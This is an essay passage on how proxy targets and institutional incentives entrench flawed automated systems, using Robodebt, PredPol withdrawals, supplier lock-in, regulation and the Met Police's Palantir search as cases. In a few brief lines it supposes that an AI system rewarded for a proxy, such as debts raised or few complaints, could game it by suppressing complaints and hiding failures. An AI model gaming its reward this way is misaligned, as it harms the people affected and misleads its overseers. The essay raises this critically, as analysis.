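Clarke's essay used biased crime prediction as an example of short-term incentives overriding long-term interests. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments, asking whether people who thought it over would prefer more crime, higher costs and human bias to less crime, lower costs and biased software. Clarke accepted the point but added that the comparison should include the risk of entrenching the software or setting a precedent for more of it.

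The effect of withdrawing a tool differs between services. In the Colorado child protection trial, teams that could consult a flawed score had better results than teams that couldn't, so removing the score might have harmed children. In the field trials of crime prediction, the software had no clear advantage over existing methods, so a force that drops it probably loses very little.

Shah also doubted that AI would make cheating harder to catch. Clarke had argued that people eventually exposed the manipulation under CompStat because human institutions are fairly easy to understand, and that machine learning systems are not. Shah replied that a model is easier to inspect than a human brain, so replacing one employee with one model shouldn't make much difference. He agreed that a single model replacing a whole institution would probably be harder to understand. Another commenter objected that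 it is much harder to find out why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post than to ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page.

One large advantage of models is that an auditor can give them the same burglary report a thousand times and change only the victim's name or address, which nobody can do with a police officer. But this works only if someone can still find the model, and in Bristol nobody could.

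### Robodebt and its savings target

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Its software followed fixed rules and used no machine learning, so it could not have learned to hide anything. The scheme is still an unusually good case for studying lock-in, because a royal commission (a public inquiry that can compel evidence) later obtained more than 958,000 government documents. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview of events.

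In May 2015 the government adopted a package of welfare measures that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Most of the savings were to come from comparing benefit records with tax records. Officials had identified 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years and expected gross savings of A$1.1 billion from pursuing them, or about A$1,270 each.

This estimate used a discrepancy between two databases as a proxy for a debt. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. So they had probably already found most of the money, and the remaining files were likely to contain smaller debts or none.

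Under the old procedure, an officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Robodebt left this work to recipients. They had to go online and explain discrepancies that were up to five years old, although the department had told people on its website to keep payslips for only six months. If they didn't reply, or couldn't disprove the figure, the system calculated a debt by averaging their income.

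### How averaging created debts

Australian welfare payments depend on how much a person earns each fortnight. Employers gave the tax office total earnings for a longer period, which could be the whole financial year (July to June). The system divided the total equally among the fortnights in that period.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December. In January she stops work to study, and for the next 13 fortnights she correctly reports no income and receives a benefit of A$500 each fortnight. Under simplified rules, she can earn A$400 a fortnight before her benefit falls, after which it drops by 50 cents for each extra dollar. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year.

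1. The system divides A$26,000 by 26 and concludes that she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight.
2. That is A$600 over the limit, so it concludes that her benefit should have been A$300 lower.
3. Over 13 fortnights, the supposed overpayment is A$3,900.
4. A 10% penalty brings the debt to A$4,290.

She owes nothing. If her employer had given the dates she worked, the system would have spread her income over July to December and found no overpayment, but employers only had to give the financial year.

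Deanna Amato, who later took the government to court, was in a similar position. She had worked full-time for six months before claiming a student benefit. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the royal commission, says that among people with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of those on Newstart, the main unemployment benefit, had a stable income over the year. Averaging gave the wrong fortnightly income for nearly everyone else, though this didn't always produce a false debt.

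The design of the scheme made these mistakes hard to correct. Officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. Many letters went to old addresses, and the debt notices didn't explain how the debt had been calculated. Only about 40% of people had made contact during the 2015 pilots, so officials could have foreseen that averaging would decide most cases. By late January 2017, the online system had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with.

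Robodebt treated a failure to reply as proof of a debt, so the total value of debts could grow whenever a letter was lost or someone gave up on the website. People chose these methods, largely to save on staff. An AI system rewarded for that total might well have found them too.

### Warnings inside and outside government

The Department of Human Services paid benefits and designed the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy. In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not comply with the law. Human Services passed this on to ministers in February 2015 and said the scheme would need new legislation. By early March, a draft of the Cabinet proposal said no new legislation was needed and did not mention averaging. Cabinet approved the scheme that month.

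From September 2016 the system sent out 20,000 notices a week, which matched the number of cases staff had previously reviewed in a year. Within three months newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts, some of whom had first heard about the debts from debt collectors. They also reported a young man's suicide. The country's main body for welfare charities wrote to the minister to explain why averaging gave wrong results. The commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at this point. Ministers instead attacked the critics and insisted that the system had not changed.

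The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates government departments, looked into the scheme in early 2017. Social Services supplied new legal advice that supported averaging as a last resort, and at first left out the advice from 2014. When the Ombudsman asked for earlier advice, senior officials handed it over but falsely said that the scheme had since changed. The Ombudsman's April report, written with substantial input from Human Services staff, concluded that the system followed the law. Ministers and officials then used the report to answer everyone who questioned the scheme.

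The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later examined the conduct of six people. It found that Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that Mark Withnell of Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services staff during work on the Cabinet proposal. It found that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct. They included Scott Morrison, who had authorised development of the scheme as minister and later became prime minister. There was not enough admissible evidence to refer Wilson or Withnell to prosecutors.

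Clarke describes regulatory capture in terms of companies lobbying governments. In this case, the government departments under investigation controlled what the investigator saw. They also created some of the ambiguity that Clarke describes, because after April 2017 an outsider could reasonably have thought the scheme was at least arguably legal.

### Losing in private

People could challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on it, ruled that averaging was not a lawful way to establish a debt, and ruled the same way four more times that year. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the tribunal was not satisfied with debts based on averaging in 431 cases and accepted averaging in 114. The royal commission found that the decisions accepting averaging hadn't considered the relevant law.

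The scheme continued despite the department's losses at the tribunal because hardly anyone knew about them. The tribunal held its first-tier hearings in private and didn't publish the decisions. An appeal to the second tier would have made a case public, but the department didn't appeal Carney's rulings. It carried out the tribunal's orders for the people who had complained but kept averaging everyone else's income.

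Some of the people responsible may not have known much about the rulings either. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch hadn't read the key decision. She told the commission that it was impossible to read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. Her branch had 400 people, so each would have had to read about 33 decisions a year.

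Most people who appealed won, so anyone who looked only at their outcomes would have thought the safeguards worked. Quiet settlements can suppress complaints and hide failures, both of which Christiano predicts AI will do.

### The court cases and the bill

The government did not renew Carney's appointment to the tribunal when it ended in September 2017. The commission found too little evidence to infer that this was an attempt to avoid scrutiny. Leaving the tribunal freed him to criticise the scheme in public, and in 2018 he published an article arguing that averaging was unlawful. The article and another tribunal decision prompted Social Services to consult a law firm, which advised in a draft in August 2018 that averaging was not permissible. Officials never had the advice finalised and did not act on it.

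In early 2019 a recipient named Masterton took her case to the Federal Court, where a judge could give a public ruling. The department reduced her debt to nil, hoping to end the case, but it also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers. The Solicitor-General advised in September that averaging income could not prove a debt without other evidence. The government then settled a case brought by another recipient, Amato, and accepted a court declaration to that effect. On 19 November it announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaged income alone.

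The correction took five years because ministers wanted the savings and officials concealed the legal problem. Dependence on the system had little to do with the delay. The online system worked so badly that the department had hired many temporary staff to handle enquiries, and the department could stop averaging as soon as it decided to. This supports Clarke's view that incentives, capture and ambiguity can delay a correction. The software did nothing to prevent the correction, so the case provides no evidence about whether AI could make such a delay permanent.

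The inquiry linked the scheme to at least three suicides. In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people. It also settled a class action that year, which included A$112 million in compensation, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*. After the royal commission uncovered new evidence, the claimants appealed and the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that the Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2026. It covers about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the payments are due before the end of 2026. A bill to protect the payments from tax and benefit deductions passed in September, according to OPAX's *Knox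 Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026).

News reports put the total cost at A$2.4 billion, but that figure appears to combine the settlements, including legal costs, with A$1.751 billion of cancelled debts, much of which people had never owed. Refunds and settlements alone come to about A$1.4 billion. The scheme was supposed to save more than A$1 billion.

### Police forces that gave up PredPol

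Police forces gave up PredPol with much less of a fight than the Australian government put up over Robodebt.

| Force | Period of use | Who ended it | Main reason given | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kent | 2013–2018 | The force | Hard to show that it reduced crime | Considered its own software or another product |
| Santa Cruz | 2011–2017 | The police chief, then the city council | Relations with residents and racial bias | Neighbourhood policing |
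| Los Angeles | 2011–2020 | The police chief | Cost during the pandemic | A new programme of data-informed, community-focused policing |

Kent Police had paid about £100,000 a year for PredPol. A senior officer said the software was good at predicting where crimes would happen, but that it was harder to show the force had used the predictions to reduce crime. The earlier trial in Kent had tested only the accuracy of the predictions.

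Santa Cruz, California, one of PredPol's first customers, went furthest. Its police chief, Andy Mills, suspended the software in 2017 because he thought it set officers against residents. In June 2020 Santa Cruz became the first American city to ban predictive policing, by a unanimous vote of its council. The council can still approve a system if evidence shows that it will not perpetuate bias.

Campaigners in Los Angeles had opposed the PredPol software for years, and in March 2019 the police department's inspector general reported that the data were too inconsistent to show whether it worked. But when the department dropped PredPol in April 2020, the chief, Michel Moore, cited the budget. If that was his real reason, the department could bring back similar software when it has more money. Campaigners also argued that the replacement programme would keep sending officers to the same neighbourhoods.

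Clarke wrote in September 2020 that police departments kept using biased prediction software because it helped them meet their targets. By then, Santa Cruz and Los Angeles had stopped using one such program, PredPol. These withdrawals are only weak evidence that departments can give up software that helps them meet targets, because PredPol had little measurable effect on crime figures, so a chief who dropped it risked little. A system that lowered recorded crime by discouraging victims from reporting would be much harder to give up, because recorded crime would rise as soon as reporting became easier, and the chief who had removed the system would have to explain the increase.

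### Dependence on suppliers

A force may also find it hard to leave a supplier whose software does little to reduce crime. For *Infrastructure shortcuts*, Marciniak interviewed 18 people from 14 British and American police forces and 12 employees of five prediction companies. He found that police analysts could often build a forecasting model themselves but struggled with the supporting work, such as extracting data from old databases, fixing bugs and keeping servers running. Companies could do this work once on rented cloud servers and sell the result to many forces.

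Marciniak warns of technical lock-in and of lock-in through lost knowledge. When the New York police moved from a Palantir product to one from IBM, the two sides disagreed over how to transfer the analysis that officers had built up in Palantir's system, as well as the raw data. Analysts who no longer study crime records may also stop noticing when a pattern has another explanation, and the force may lose the ability to rethink its approach, which is a small-scale example of Clarke's dependency mechanism.

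The interviews show how analysts could lose skills, but Marciniak didn't measure whether they did. He also found signs of the opposite problem. British trials of prediction software seldom led to a permanent system, some ended when the money for extra patrols ran out, and many officers doubted that they learned anything new from the maps.

One product manager said the company measured success by whether crime had fallen, which the manager called "the lowest hanging fruit". Harm caused by police and residents' opinions of them were harder to measure. A force that relies on its supplier for evaluation may therefore get the same proxy in both the software and the report on whether it works.

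Cities are likely to depend more on private companies as those companies combine more tools. In the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the law professor Elizabeth Joh expects forecasts, number plate readers, gunshot detectors and video analysis to be combined on platforms that private companies design and sell. A city could then struggle to drop a bad forecast without losing its camera searches. Joh doubts that American constitutional law will restrain these systems much, because courts let officers draw on many kinds of information when deciding whether someone is suspicious.

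### Bans and disclosure rules

The European Union has gone further than most governments by banning one kind of crime prediction. Since 2 February 2025, its Artificial Intelligence Act has prohibited selling or using AI to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment is based solely on profiling them or on their personality traits and characteristics. The ban does not apply to AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

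The word "solely" narrows the ban, because a force could argue that its officers also consider recent, verified facts about a suspect. Systems that combine profiling with other evidence count as high-risk and must meet requirements such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Under European Commission guidelines, forecasts about places generally fall outside the ban, so PredPol's maps would probably still be legal. The Act would probably not have covered Robodebt, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The ban also doesn't cover a chatbot rewarded for receiving few complaints.

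Disclosure rules are broader but easier to neglect. In February 2024 the British government required central departments to publish records of the algorithms they use in decisions affecting the public. By January 2025, only 33 records had appeared, according to parliament's Public Accounts Committee. The requirement does not cover police forces, though they can publish records voluntarily. New York City has required its police to publish policies on their surveillance technology since 2020, but a city inspector found in 2022 that many of the policies used such general, repetitive language that a resident could read one without learning what a particular system does.

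The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It urged departments to explain automated decisions in plain language and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms behind them. It also proposed a body to audit automated decisions, a legal duty on departments to help the Ombudsman, and publication of important first-tier tribunal decisions. The government has since changed how departments prepare Cabinet proposals and respond to the Ombudsman. But in March 2026, Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was still calling for a law on automated decisions (*NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, 2026).

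Publishing the tribunal decisions would probably have shortened Robodebt more than publishing the algorithm would have. Critics had worked out by the end of 2016 that the system averaged incomes, and ministers ignored them. Ministers would have found it harder to ignore hundreds of published rulings that lawyers for other recipients could have quoted.

### Using AI to find police misconduct

AI can also help to expose failures. In spring 2026 London's Metropolitan Police used Palantir software for a week to search its staff records for signs of misconduct. Feldman, in *Met could expand Palantir AI use after rogue officer crackdown*, says the data included sickness records, overtime, expenses, building access and complaints from the public. Officers did not know about the search. The software looked for unusual patterns, such as an officer claiming to be at work without having entered the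 building.

The force sent warning notices to 615 officers and put 100 under investigation for gross misconduct. Feldman reports two arrests, while Hindustan Times' *Good bot, bad bot* reports three. In October the force dismissed the head of its volunteer officers. Investigators had found that he used his work phone to copy intimate images of a woman, according to Hits Radio's *Chief of Met volunteer force fired over intimate images after Palantir probe*.

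These are substantial results for a contract that cost nearly £500,000, according to News Ghana's *AI Monitoring Tool Triggers Met Police Investigations*. But 598 of the 615 notices concerned abuse of the shift system, which leaves an obvious trail in the data. An officer who bullies a victim into dropping a complaint may leave none. If the force judged its integrity by the number of officers the software caught, it would be using another proxy, one biased towards misconduct that its computers already record. Using complaints as an input also gives dishonest officers a new reason to discourage them.

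Nobody outside the force has published a test of how often the software flags innocent people. The force described some of the suspicious behaviour as uncorroborated. Adshead (2026), in *Met Palantir pilot*, finds gaps in the force's data protection assessment on surveillance, transparency and consultation with staff. The Metropolitan Police Federation, which represents more than 30,000 officers, objected to the level of suspicion.

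The search also became part of a larger argument about buying from Palantir. The mayor, Sadiq Khan, blocked a much bigger contract over concerns about how the force had arranged it, and the force's commissioner replied that London would be less safe without it (Wood, 2026, *Met chief says London will be ‘less safe’ after Khan blocks Palantir*). By December Palantir was back at the force for a pilot (Jaffer, 2026, *Low public trust in Met police AI as Palantir returns*). A former commissioner, Cressida Dick, has been a paid adviser to the company since September 2025, though she denies lobbying for it (Novara Media, 2026, *Ex-Met Police Boss Works As Paid Advisor for Palantir*). These events show how soon a police force can come to describe a supplier as necessary for public safety. They don't prove regulatory capture, and an elected mayor was able to stop the larger deal.

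The same kind of search could help find falsified crime figures. In Washington, software could have read the edit logs that nobody checked and identified the captain who reclassified 360 thefts. It would have had to send its findings to someone outside his chain of command, because his superiors were asking for lower figures.
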